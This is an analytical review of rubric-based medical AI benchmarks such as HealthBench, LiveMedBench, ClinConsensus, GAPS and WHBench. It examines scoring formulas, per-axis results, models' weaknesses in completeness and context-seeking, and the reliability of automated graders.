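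The last answer is more worrying because it recommends a useless drug with possible side effects, yet scores higher than an answer whose only fault is not naming the virus. Additive scoring allows this because points for good advice can make up for bad advice. It can also reward longer answers, since each extra piece of advice might meet another criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares several medical benchmarks, reports that HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark that uses real chats with clinicians, adjusts scores for answer length.

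Avoiding an error adds no points under this formula. A blank answer to the norovirus question scores 0, even though it doesn't recommend antibiotics. A reply that only recommends antibiotics scores −8/30, or −0.27.

Papers differ in how they handle negative scores. Hisada and colleagues say that HealthBench averages the scores for all conversations and then clips the average, raising it to 0 if it is negative. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the same procedure. Yan and colleagues clip the score for each case before averaging, as does the pseudocode that Ravichandran and colleagues give for HealthBench.

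Changing negative case scores to 0 before averaging, known as clipping, can greatly increase a model's average. If a model scores 0.8 on one case and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.2, but clipping the −0.4 to 0 raises the average to 0.4. Clipping each case also hides the difference between an unhelpful answer and a harmful one, because both get 0. Two published scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the testers clipped them in the same way.

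Every conversation counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example with two criteria worth 5 points each, so a response that misses one loses half of the possible points. In the norovirus rubric, a response that misses a 5-point criterion loses a sixth of the possible points. An axis with 39% of the criteria may therefore have more or less than 39% of the influence on the final score.

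### Calculating a score for each axis

Testers can score each axis separately by applying the same formula to only the criteria labelled with that axis, as Inspect Evals does for HealthBench. The short answer that names norovirus in plain language gets 10/10 for accuracy, 2/2 for communication quality, and zero for both completeness and context awareness. Its overall score of 0.40 does not show these differences. If the answer also advises antibiotics, its accuracy score falls to 2/10.

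Yan and colleagues instead calculate error rates for their axes. An answer makes an error when it fails to meet a positive criterion or meets a negative one, and avoiding an error counts as a success. Each criterion counts the same, regardless of its points.

That last rule can make one axis look easier than another. In the norovirus rubric, a blank answer fails to name the virus but also avoids recommending antibiotics, so its error rate for accuracy is 50%. Its error rate for completeness is 100%, because both completeness criteria require something to be present. The gap appears only because the accuracy axis includes a negative criterion and the completeness axis doesn't. Any comparison of error rates across axes could have this problem if some axes have a larger share of negative criteria.

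Yes-or-no grading also forces the grader to mark a partly met criterion as either met or unmet. For example, if a criterion requires the warning signs of dehydration, an answer might tell the patient to watch for dehydration without explaining how to recognise it. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) allows partial credit for some criteria. A criterion can earn full credit, half credit or nothing, and an outright error loses half a credit. Each dimension of the answer gets its own score.

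In one example from that study, an answer fully met one of seven criteria, partly met three and missed three, for a score of 35.7 out of 100. With yes-or-no grading, it would have scored 14.3 if the grader rejected the partial matches and 57.1 if it accepted them. Partial credit gives a more sensible result here, but the grader must also decide what counts as a partial match. HealthBench's designers avoid that by asking simpler questions, and can split a broad requirement into several criteria if the details matter.

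### Requiring a minimum number of criteria

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, object to additive scoring because an answer can earn points on scattered criteria while leaving out important safety checks or next steps. To address this, they give an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 yes-or-no criteria for its case, which all count equally. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases.

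Physicians wrote the cases and criteria using a shared list of 73 general requirements, such as avoiding unexplained jargon and encouraging follow-up. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. The fixed number of criteria per case came from a pilot, in which most cases needed 28 to 32. Each case took physicians roughly 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review, which helps explain why other teams want to automate the work.

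Once an answer meets 10 criteria, its score rises in equal steps until it reaches 100% at 30.

| Criteria met | Share of criteria | ClinConsensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

To choose the minimum number of criteria, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians grade the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the researchers rounded to 10. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have received no credit.

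These physicians probably wrote short answers and left out things that seemed obvious, so we shouldn't conclude that half of them gave dangerous advice. HealthBench produced a similar result, with physicians scoring 0.13 without AI and 0.48 with access to OpenAI's models from April 2025, according to Inspect Evals. Both rubrics reward thoroughness that physicians value enough to list as criteria but rarely show in their own written answers. The scores don't show whether patients are better off with the longer answers.

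The minimum has a large effect on models' scores. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but got a ClinConsensus score of 32.9%. The gap between the two figures was 19 to 22 points for all 11 models. Zheng and colleagues think this means that many answers meet scattered criteria without reaching the minimum.

The gap doesn't show that, because the formula would produce it even if every answer cleared the minimum. A model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case, or about 15.6 out of 30, would clear the minimum easily each time but score only about 32%. The scores are also low partly by design. The researchers had physicians grade answers from three leading models and removed cases where the combined score was above 50%, so the remaining cases are harder than the original set.

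In the same study, the models met 60.2% of the general criteria, which cover things like communication, disclaimers and safety rules, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the medical content of a particular case. All 11 models did better on the general criteria. So models can do worse on medical content than on communication, and much depends on how specific the medical criteria are.

ClinConsensus counts every criterion equally, so an answer can reach the minimum with ten minor points and still fail to tell the patient to call an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal points don't reflect how serious an error is, and leave different weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the model passes every check, according to *InclusionMed*. A model therefore can't make up for a missed check by passing others, but missing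 one check gives the same result as missing them all.

### Taking criteria from guidelines

In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to rubrics like HealthBench's, arguing that physicians write and weight the criteria by hand without a clear reason for ranking one above another. Different cases may therefore follow different standards, and nothing formally connects a "correct" answer to the medical evidence. They also think the method is too slow to cover many specialties.

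Some of HealthBench's criteria support this criticism. When physicians checked the Japanese adaptation, over a third of the issues they corrected came from the original rubrics, according to Hisada and colleagues. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medicine, apparently because different physicians had written the criteria and nobody had reconciled them. Other criteria were duplicates or broke off mid-sentence.

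GAPS takes its criteria from clinical guidelines instead. The first version has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria about the most common type of lung cancer. It draws on a guideline from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network and on research found by following the guideline's citations back through three rounds. An AI agent searches this collection for evidence on each question, giving priority to guidelines, then to reviews of several studies, then to individual trials. It drafts an answer, turns the answer into criteria and records the source of each one.

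Positive criteria fall into three groups. "Must-have" criteria cover the main recommendation, such as the right treatment, "should-have" criteria cover important conditions and adjustments, and "nice-to-have" criteria cover extras such as optional monitoring. Negative criteria also have levels, from small mistakes that don't affect the recommendation to critical errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take. Three language models grade each answer by majority vote.

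The formula is similar to LiveMedBench's, except that a single critical error sets the score for that question to zero. If advising antibiotics counted as critical in the norovirus rubric, the answer that does everything else right would fall from 0.73 to 0. This rewards caution and fits medicine better than a system in which good advice can offset a dangerous mistake. However, a grader's mistake on one criterion can also reduce an otherwise perfect score to zero.

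Sorting criteria by importance helps with interpreting omissions, because a missing must-have is a much bigger concern than a missing nice-to-have, and a single completeness score doesn't distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues found that all five models they tested met must-have criteria most often and nice-to-have criteria least often, a pattern they call a "completeness gap". GPT-5 met over 80% of the must-haves on questions that asked for facts or explanations. Some of the gap is reasonable, since a sensible doctor with limited time would also leave out less important points.

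Fixed criteria also let researchers alter a question and grade the new answers by the same standard. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant details to questions about treatment decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 0.62 to 0.60. When they added a false or misleading claim, it fell to 0.33. With only 17 questions of this type, the exact figures are uncertain, but the second drop is large. An exam-style question could test the same weakness, though it wouldn't show whether the model corrected the false claim or just ignored it.

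Designers who base a rubric on guidelines still have to use their judgement to choose a guideline and decide how many points a must-have is worth compared with an extra. GAPS also deducts a small amount for material that doesn't match any positive criterion, which discourages padding. But this could penalise a useful remark for which the agent wrote no criterion, whereas HealthBench would ignore it.

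The bigger limitation is that guidelines are useful for choosing a treatment or the interval between scans, but much less so for explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient or deciding which missing fact to ask about first. GAPS has no axis for communication quality or context awareness. Because its first guideline comes from the United States, an answer could also lose points for recommending the best treatment available at a patient's local hospital.

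## What free-text benchmarks find on each axis

### Overall scores on LiveMedBench

LiveMedBench, the benchmark built from online medical discussions, has been hard for every model tried. Yan and colleagues ran 38 models on all 2,756 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 (38.5%), Grok 4.1 (28.3%) and Baichuan M3 (25.6%), the best of the specialised medical models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.3%. The newest models tested date from about January 2026, so stronger ones released since may do better.

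For four of the models, Yan and colleagues compare the results with HealthBench scores.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | LiveMedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 2% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0% | 5% |

HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI picked because models did badly on them. Yan and colleagues conclude that LiveMedBench is about as difficult. That fits the first two models well, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks third on HealthBench and first on LiveMedBench, so the two benchmarks don't seem to measure quite the same things.

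The researchers also checked whether models do worse on cases posted after their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Of the 38 models, 32 (84%) scored lower on these newer cases than on the full set. The researchers attribute this to both contamination, meaning that models saw the older discussions in training, and outdated medical knowledge. The drops are small, though, the largest being about 4 points, for Kimi K2. The full set includes the newer cases, so the real difference between old and new cases is somewhat bigger. But newer cases may also be harder for unrelated reasons, such as a different mix of specialties, and a model that had memorised the physicians' replies should score far above 39%.

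### Error rates by axis

For six of the models, Yan and colleagues give the percentage of criteria on each axis that the model got wrong.

| Axis | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 | Baichuan M3 | GPT-OSS 120B | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Safety | 38.2 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Context awareness | 48.3 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 56.4 | 58.1 | 65.1 |
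| Completeness | 49.6 | 58.4 | 64.0 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 68.5 |
| Communication quality | 50.4 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 67.0 |

Accuracy has the lowest error rate for five of the six models. The paper says this is true of all six, but GPT-OSS has a very slightly lower error rate on safety. GPT-5.2 still fails more than a third of the accuracy criteria, so its accuracy is high only relative to the other axes. A model can fail an accuracy criterion by leaving something out, for instance by never naming norovirus as the likely cause, so this doesn't mean that a third of GPT-5.2's statements are false.

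The three weakest axes are too close to rank. GPT-5.2's error rates on them are within about 2 points of one another, and chance alone could move the rate on the context axis by 2 or 3 points because that axis has only about 1,300 criteria. The gap of 11 to 13 points between these axes and accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from how the researchers count errors. Their method makes axes with many negative criteria look easier, and such criteria would most naturally belong to accuracy and safety.

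The paper's appendix mistakenly lists "Community Quality" among the weak axes. The axis that the paper defines and measures is communication quality, so the result concerns how clearly the models write, not communities.

Yan and colleagues infer from these error rates that current training optimises for factual correctness and neglects thoroughness and context. They didn't examine how the models were trained, so this explanation is a guess.

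In the results by theme, even the top models often fail in context-seeking cases, although only about 124 cases have this theme. Most models do comparatively well on cases about matching the user's expertise, even though communication quality has the highest error rate for three of the six models. This is possible because a theme score includes every criterion in a case, so a model can do well on cases about communication by getting the medical content right.

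### What the headline score rewards

Developers can raise a LiveMedBench score much more by improving accuracy than by improving context awareness, because accuracy has more than six times as many criteria. Context awareness makes up 7.8% of the criteria, and GPT-5.2's error rate on them is 48.3%, so removing all of those errors would raise its score by about 3.8 percentage points.

| Axis | Error rate | Share of criteria | Gain from removing all errors | Same error rate, HealthBench's shares |
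|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 51.2% | 19.2 points | 12.4 points |
| Completeness | 49.6% | 24.7% | 12.2 points | 19.3 points |
| Communication quality | 50.4% | 9.4% | 4.7 points | 4.0 points |
| Context awareness | 48.3% | 7.8% | 3.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Safety | 38.2% | 6.9% | 2.6 points | No such axis |

These gains are in the share of criteria satisfied, not in the published score, which weights criteria by their points and counts negative scores as zero. GPT-5.2 satisfies about 57% of all criteria but scores 39.2%. The main reason is probably that avoiding an error satisfies a criterion but earns no points. In the norovirus rubric, an answer that only names the virus in plain language satisfies three of the six criteria, one of them by not recommending antibiotics, but scores 0.40.

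With that caveat, halving GPT-5.2's accuracy errors would add 9.6 points to its score, while removing all its context and communication errors would add 8.5. About 45% of the criteria it fails are accuracy criteria, even though accuracy is its best axis. So although models are weak on context, developers gain little on the benchmark by improving it.

The last column shows how much this depends on the mix of criteria the designers chose. If GPT-5.2 had the same error rates on a test with HealthBench's mix, completeness would offer the largest gain, and the gain from context awareness would double.

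### Why the worst answers fail

Yan and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to describe what went wrong, and why, in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of the six models. They gave it the patient's question, the reference answer and the model's answer for each case, then sorted its descriptions into seven types of error.

The most common failure was neglecting the patient's context, such as ignoring a test result or an existing illness. It accounted for 35% of GPT-5.2's failures and 48% of Qwen3-14B's, with the other models in between. For most models, the second most common was applying guidelines too broadly or rigidly, at 22% to 32%. Gaps in knowledge accounted for 8% of GPT-5.2's failures, and the audit found no invented facts among them.

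Under 8% of the rubric's criteria concern context, but problems with context may be more common than the context axis suggests, because the rubric and the audit classify errors differently. If a model recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy to a pregnant patient, the rubric may count this as a safety or accuracy error, while the audit would count it as neglect of context.

The percentages are not very reliable. The instructions to GPT-4.1 included a sample explanation in which a model recognised the disease but failed to account for the patient's pregnancy. This example of neglected context may have biased GPT-4.1 towards similar explanations. None of the seven types covers plain omission, so an answer that left out the warning signs had to be classified as another type. The percentages add up to 123% for GPT-OSS and 133% for Qwen3-14B, which could mean that some cases had more than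 one label, but they add up to exactly 100% for the other four models. The physicians who checked samples of the cases, criteria and grades didn't check these explanations.

Some of the cases on which models score worst may themselves be flawed. Yan and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that different models fail on different cases. They measured the overlap between two models' lists of worst cases by dividing the number of cases on both lists by the number on either, and got an average of 0.24. At that level, two lists of 100 would share about 39 cases, compared with about 4 if the lists were unrelated. Some cases may be difficult for every model, but flawed questions or rubrics could explain part of the overlap.

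In a second experiment, the researchers ran the six models on cases from January 2026, with and without a system that retrieves medical texts, to test whether retrieval helps.

| Model | All cases | January 2026, no retrieval | January 2026, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
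| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

The paper gives conflicting explanations for model failures. Its introduction says retrieval confirms that failures "stem from knowledge gaps rather than innate reasoning deficits", but its appendix says leading models have the necessary facts and struggle to apply them to the patient.

Each conclusion is plausible, but for different models. Retrieval brought Qwen3-14B, a small model, back to its score on the full set, so missing knowledge probably explains its low score on the January cases. For GPT-5.2, retrieval added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with only one month of cases and leaves almost all of the missing 63 points unexplained. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 has more trouble with applying knowledge than with lacking it. The system may have retrieved the wrong texts, or the missing points may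 be for advice that one physician happened to give and no guideline contains. Giving GPT-5.2 the exact guideline that supports each criterion would be a better test.

### HealthBench's results by axis

Results on HealthBench are partly different. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for Synduct, tested its medical assistant DR. INFO on HealthBench Hard. They also compared it with OpenEvidence and Pathway on 100 of the benchmark's conversations. All three products look up medical sources before they answer.

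| Axis | DR. INFO, 1,000 conversations | DR. INFO, 100 | OpenEvidence, 100 | Pathway, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Completeness | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A company that tests its own product against competitors has an interest in the ranking, but less reason to care about which axes each product does best on. All three products are clearly weakest on completeness and context awareness, as on LiveMedBench. But communication quality is the best axis for DR. INFO and Pathway and the second best for OpenEvidence, while on LiveMedBench it has the highest error rate for GPT-5.2.

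General models, at least those from early 2025, show the same two weaknesses, in context awareness and completeness. Ravichandran and colleagues estimate from a chart in the original HealthBench paper that Grok 3 scored about 0.16 for context awareness and 0.20 for completeness on the Hard conversations. They note that OpenAI hasn't published results by axis for the GPT-5 family.

OpenAI's own charts for those models separate false statements from other failings. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking scored 67.2% on HealthBench and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, while o3 scored 59.8% and 31.6%. On the Hard conversations, it reports inaccuracy rates of 1.6% for GPT-5-thinking and 12.9% for o3. GPT-5-thinking lost more than half the available points on HealthBench Hard while making few statements that OpenAI counted as inaccurate. OpenAI's definition of an inaccuracy may be narrower than the one used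 for the accuracy axis, but false statements are very unlikely to account for most of the lost points.

A third set, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, and GPT-5-thinking scored 95.7% on it. These criteria are more general than the rest and so may be easier, but the result suggests that most of the missing points come from details that a single physician asked for, and other physicians might not insist on all of them. On the consensus criteria about adjusting advice to global health contexts, GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of 0.0%, compared with 13.7% for GPT-4o. A model can evidently score low on context awareness and still do well on some tasks that involve context.

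HealthBench has since become less useful for comparing models. In 2026, *InclusionMed* reran it on eight models, from small ones to leading ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points, so the project replaced HealthBench with HealthBench Professional in its index.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test how well models help clinicians. Its 525 cases cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, and each has a rubric developed by physicians. OpenAI made the benchmark difficult on purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise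 would.

| Who answered | Score | Points above or below physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. OpenAI picked cases that were hard for models, so the selection shouldn't have favoured the models. But OpenAI wrote the test and sells the product that scored highest on it. Rubrics also tend to reward more thorough answers than doctors usually write, though the score takes account of length, which should reduce the models' advantage somewhat.

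GPT-5.4 scores 11 points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own, a larger gap than the 2 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The clinicians' version includes a search of medical literature, so retrieval may help more here than it helped GPT-5.2 on LiveMedBench. However, The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical tools and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

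Scores have risen since. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page, which collects published results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026. In *InclusionMed*'s independent runs, GPT-6 Astra scored between 61 and 91 on the five kinds of clinical work, so its overall score without special clinical tools must be above 61.

The same runs give the most recent results by type of criterion. A language model sorted the criteria into eight groups, and the project calculated each tested model's pass rate in each group, giving more weight to criteria worth more points.

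| What the criterion checks | Median of ten leading models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to context and resources | 79.7% | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| Advice the clinician can act on | 79.3% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Communication | 78.0% | 82.6% | 79.1% |
| Completeness | 74.5% | 73.9% | 84.2% |
| Safety | 72.6% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy | 72.4% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Instruction following | 71.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
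| Asking for missing information | 66.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Accuracy now ranks near the bottom of the axes. Seven of the ten models did better on completeness than on accuracy, the reverse of what Yan and colleagues found on LiveMedBench. This may be because newer models write more complete answers. These pass rates also aren't adjusted for length, unlike the overall score, so a long answer can pass more completeness criteria without penalty. The users differ too. A clinician asking about a patient probably gives more of the relevant facts than a worried parent does, which leaves less for the model to miss.

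The first and last groups in this table both belong to HealthBench's context-awareness axis, but their scores are at opposite ends of the range. The high score for adapting to context is based on at most 27 criteria, so a larger test could easily change it. Asking for missing information was tested on more criteria and was the weakest group for seven of the ten models.

All ten models also scored higher on tasks about communicating with patients (median 69.1) than on tasks about clinical decisions (median 55.5). Their scores varied most on safety and ethics tasks, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

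According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians also reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for free users, above those written by other physicians. The model's responses were better on accuracy, completeness and communication, and less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed facts. OpenAI was testing its own product, but if the comparison is fair, a model's answer can be incomplete by a rubric's standard and still be more complete than the one a doctor would have given.

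### Follow-up and social circumstances in WHBench

Women's health is a good area for testing whether medical advice is complete, because the right treatment often depends on a patient's age, plans for pregnancy and other conditions. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about topics such as fertility, contraception and menopause. Each model answered every question three times. Clinicians wrote reference answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses against 23 criteria, using a checklist for each question.

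Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 72.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67.1%) and GPT-5.4 (66.8%). The main grader was also a Claude model, which is a reason for caution about the top two rankings.

These percentages look higher than LiveMedBench's mainly because of the formula. WHBench adds points for each criterion a model passes and subtracts points for each one it fails, then rescales the possible totals, which run from −58 to +92, to 0–100%. An answer with a total of zero therefore gets 39%. Claude Opus 4.6's score corresponds to about 50 of the 92 positive points, which would be 55% under HealthBench's scoring. The lowest score, 35.2% for Llama 4 Scout, corresponds to a negative total.

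The researchers describe completeness as one of the largest practical gaps. Models often recommended a treatment but left out when to return, what to monitor or what the alternatives were. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the completeness criterion 65.2% of the time, OpenAI's o3 55.0% and Grok 3 43.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro never passed it and came second to last overall, which is surprising for such a strong model. One possible explanation is that its hidden reasoning used up much of the limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per response, so its visible answers were cut short.

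Models recognised urgent situations in 89% to 100% of responses and avoided biased language in 78% to 93%. All 22 models did worst at taking account of social determinants of health, such as income, insurance and access to care, with pass rates from 0.7% to 19.1%.

Maurya and colleagues call this a universal blind spot, which is probably too strong. They applied the criterion to every question, including one about whether heat from a laptop affects fertility, and only four of the 47 questions specifically target health inequalities. They instructed the models to include drug names, doses and guidelines but didn't mention the patient's circumstances. They also told the models not to ask clarifying questions, so WHBench can't test whether models look for missing context.

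A model can score well overall and still give dangerous answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 0.3 points apart overall, but the grader found unsafe advice or an unsafe omission in 47.5% of GPT-5.4's responses and 27.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The grader was told to fail any criterion that a response didn't clearly meet, so these figures may overstate the danger. The difference between the models is still worrying because both faced the same strict standard.

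### Whether the order of the axes holds

A small study by clinicians found almost the opposite order of scores across the axes to LiveMedBench. For *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria and had experts grade answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models met every style criterion and seven of the eight for following instructions, but only 39% to 45% of the safety criteria and 28% to 42% of the reasoning criteria.

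The models also did worst on the criteria that the clinicians had marked as critical, meeting only 32% to 42% of them, compared with at least 80% of the trivial ones. All three failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. However, the researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, and 33 of the 55 shared failures come from a single case, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, asthma and twins. Without that case, all three models failed the same 22 of the remaining 70 critical criteria, or 31%.

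One failure shows how hard the axes are to separate. In a patient diagnosed with heart failure, the blood marker BNP fell from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models kept the admission diagnosis and didn't use the new result. Ismail and colleagues class this as a failure of reasoning. It would probably have counted as neglect of context in the audit of LiveMedBench, and might have counted as an inaccurate conclusion or a missing fact under a different rubric.

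| Test | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMedBench | Accuracy, safety | Communication, completeness, context awareness |
| HealthBench Hard, three medical assistants | Communication, accuracy | Completeness, context awareness |
| HealthBench Professional, ten leading models | Adapting to context, actionable advice, communication | Asking for missing information |
| WHBench, selected criteria | Urgency, avoiding bias | Social circumstances |
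| Five clinician-graded cases | Style, instruction following | Reasoning |

The axes don't rank in the same order on every benchmark. LiveMedBench is the only one where accuracy ranks first and the only one where communication ranks low. A small language model wrote its criteria from physicians' forum replies, so communication's low rank probably reflects those criteria more than how models write. ClinConsensus also fits the majority pattern, since models met a larger share of its general criteria, which include communication, than of its case-specific medical criteria.

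The evidence that models leave out needed information is stronger. It comes from LiveMedBench, HealthBench Hard and WHBench's results for follow-up, which use rubrics from different authors. The newest models on HealthBench Professional are the exception, and it isn't clear whether they have improved or the test is easier in this respect. Running them on LiveMedBench, or running GPT-5.2 on HealthBench Professional and publishing its results by axis, would help settle this.

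Models' failure to ask for missing facts also appears in more than one test. Top models often failed LiveMedBench's context-seeking cases, and asking for information was the weakest skill on HealthBench Professional even for most of the leading models of late 2026. Some developers have made much more progress on this than others. GPT-6 Astra passed 74% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for this skill, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 55%.

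## Tests of the rubrics and the automated graders

On LiveMedBench, GPT-5.2 failed 37.5% of the accuracy criteria and 49.6% of the completeness criteria. Some of that 12-point gap could come from the test, because the automated grader may be stricter on some axes than on others, or the criteria on one axis may require things that a good answer doesn't need. Researchers have checked graders and rubrics in several ways, but rarely one axis at a time, so their results are only indirect evidence about the gap.

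### LiveMedBench's grader against two physicians

Yan and colleagues had two physicians grade answers to 50 randomly chosen cases, with 292 criteria in total, and compared their verdicts with those of the automated grader, GPT-4.1. They measured agreement with macro F1 because the percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. For example, if a physician decides that an answer meets 80 of 100 criteria and a grader marks all 100 as met, the two agree 80% of the time even though the grader missed all 20 failures.

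Macro F1 is the average of separate F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both raters marked as met, divided by the total number of "met" verdicts they gave. Here that is 160/180, or 0.89. The F1 for "not met" is 0, because the raters never agreed that a criterion was not met. Macro F1 is therefore 0.44, which describes the careless grader much better than 80% does.

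LiveMedBench's grader agreed with the physicians at a macro F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.89 between physicians. If about half the criteria were met and errors were equally common in both directions, the grader would disagree with a physician on about 24% of criteria, and the physicians would disagree with each other on about 11%.

Yan and colleagues also compared the grader's score for each case with the average of the physicians' scores. The correlation was 0.54 with the rubric and only 0.26 when the same model judged holistically. The holistic scores were too high, which the researchers attribute partly to a bias toward long answers. With 50 cases, both correlations are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the rubric and about 0 to 0.5 for holistic judging. The rubric is probably the better method, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation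 in the physicians' scores unexplained.

Random grading mistakes would make the gap between axes look smaller. Suppose a model truly fails 30% of accuracy criteria and 50% of completeness criteria, and the grader gets 24% of its verdicts wrong on both axes. The measured failure rates would be about 40% and 50%, so the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 10.

However, the grader could create a gap between the axes if its mistakes differ by axis. If GPT-5.2 really failed 37.5% of the criteria on both axes, wrongly failing about one in five of the completeness criteria that the answers met would raise the completeness failure rate to 49.6%. A grader that disagrees with physicians on roughly a quarter of criteria could plausibly do that, and the published agreement figures can't rule it out because they combine all the axes.

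### Whether graders recognise an incomplete answer

Completeness may be especially hard to grade because the grader has to notice what is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a medical version of Llama) and GPT-5 Mini as graders. Each model graded answers using a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist of yes-or-no criteria specific to each question.

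One of their two datasets, MedExpert, has 540 model answers to 108 questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed what each answer left out and rated how harmful each omission could be. They found an omission worse than "mild" in 34% of the answers. The other has 1,281 HealthBench conversations with lay users.

The researchers measured how well each grader separates complete from incomplete answers by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen complete answer higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The graders' AUCs were 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians using the graders to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers. Showing the graders examples graded by clinicians made them call more answers incomplete, but did not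 make them better at identifying which ones were.

Even when a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader noted that the answer left out the signs that should make someone stop exercising and the conditions that make lifting unsafe. Both criticisms seem reasonable. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the graders, judged whether the reasons matched, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

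The graders erred in both directions. When they rejected an answer that the clinician had accepted, the reason was usually a gap that the clinician considered inessential. Most of the answers they accepted against the clinician's judgment contained an omission that they had failed to detect.

In the HealthBench half of the study, the "clinician" labels are a language model's grades. HealthBench provides an "ideal" answer for many conversations, but no physician's verdict on whether that answer is complete. DeLucia and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 check each ideal answer against the physicians' positive criteria, and they called it complete if it met at least 75% of them. Graders that used the same criteria as a checklist got an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, mostly because they were repeating GPT-4.1's task, and the researchers leave those results out of the range of 0.49 to 0.66. The remaining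 HealthBench results are also hard to interpret, because a general scale can fail to reproduce a checklist score even if graders agree with clinicians.

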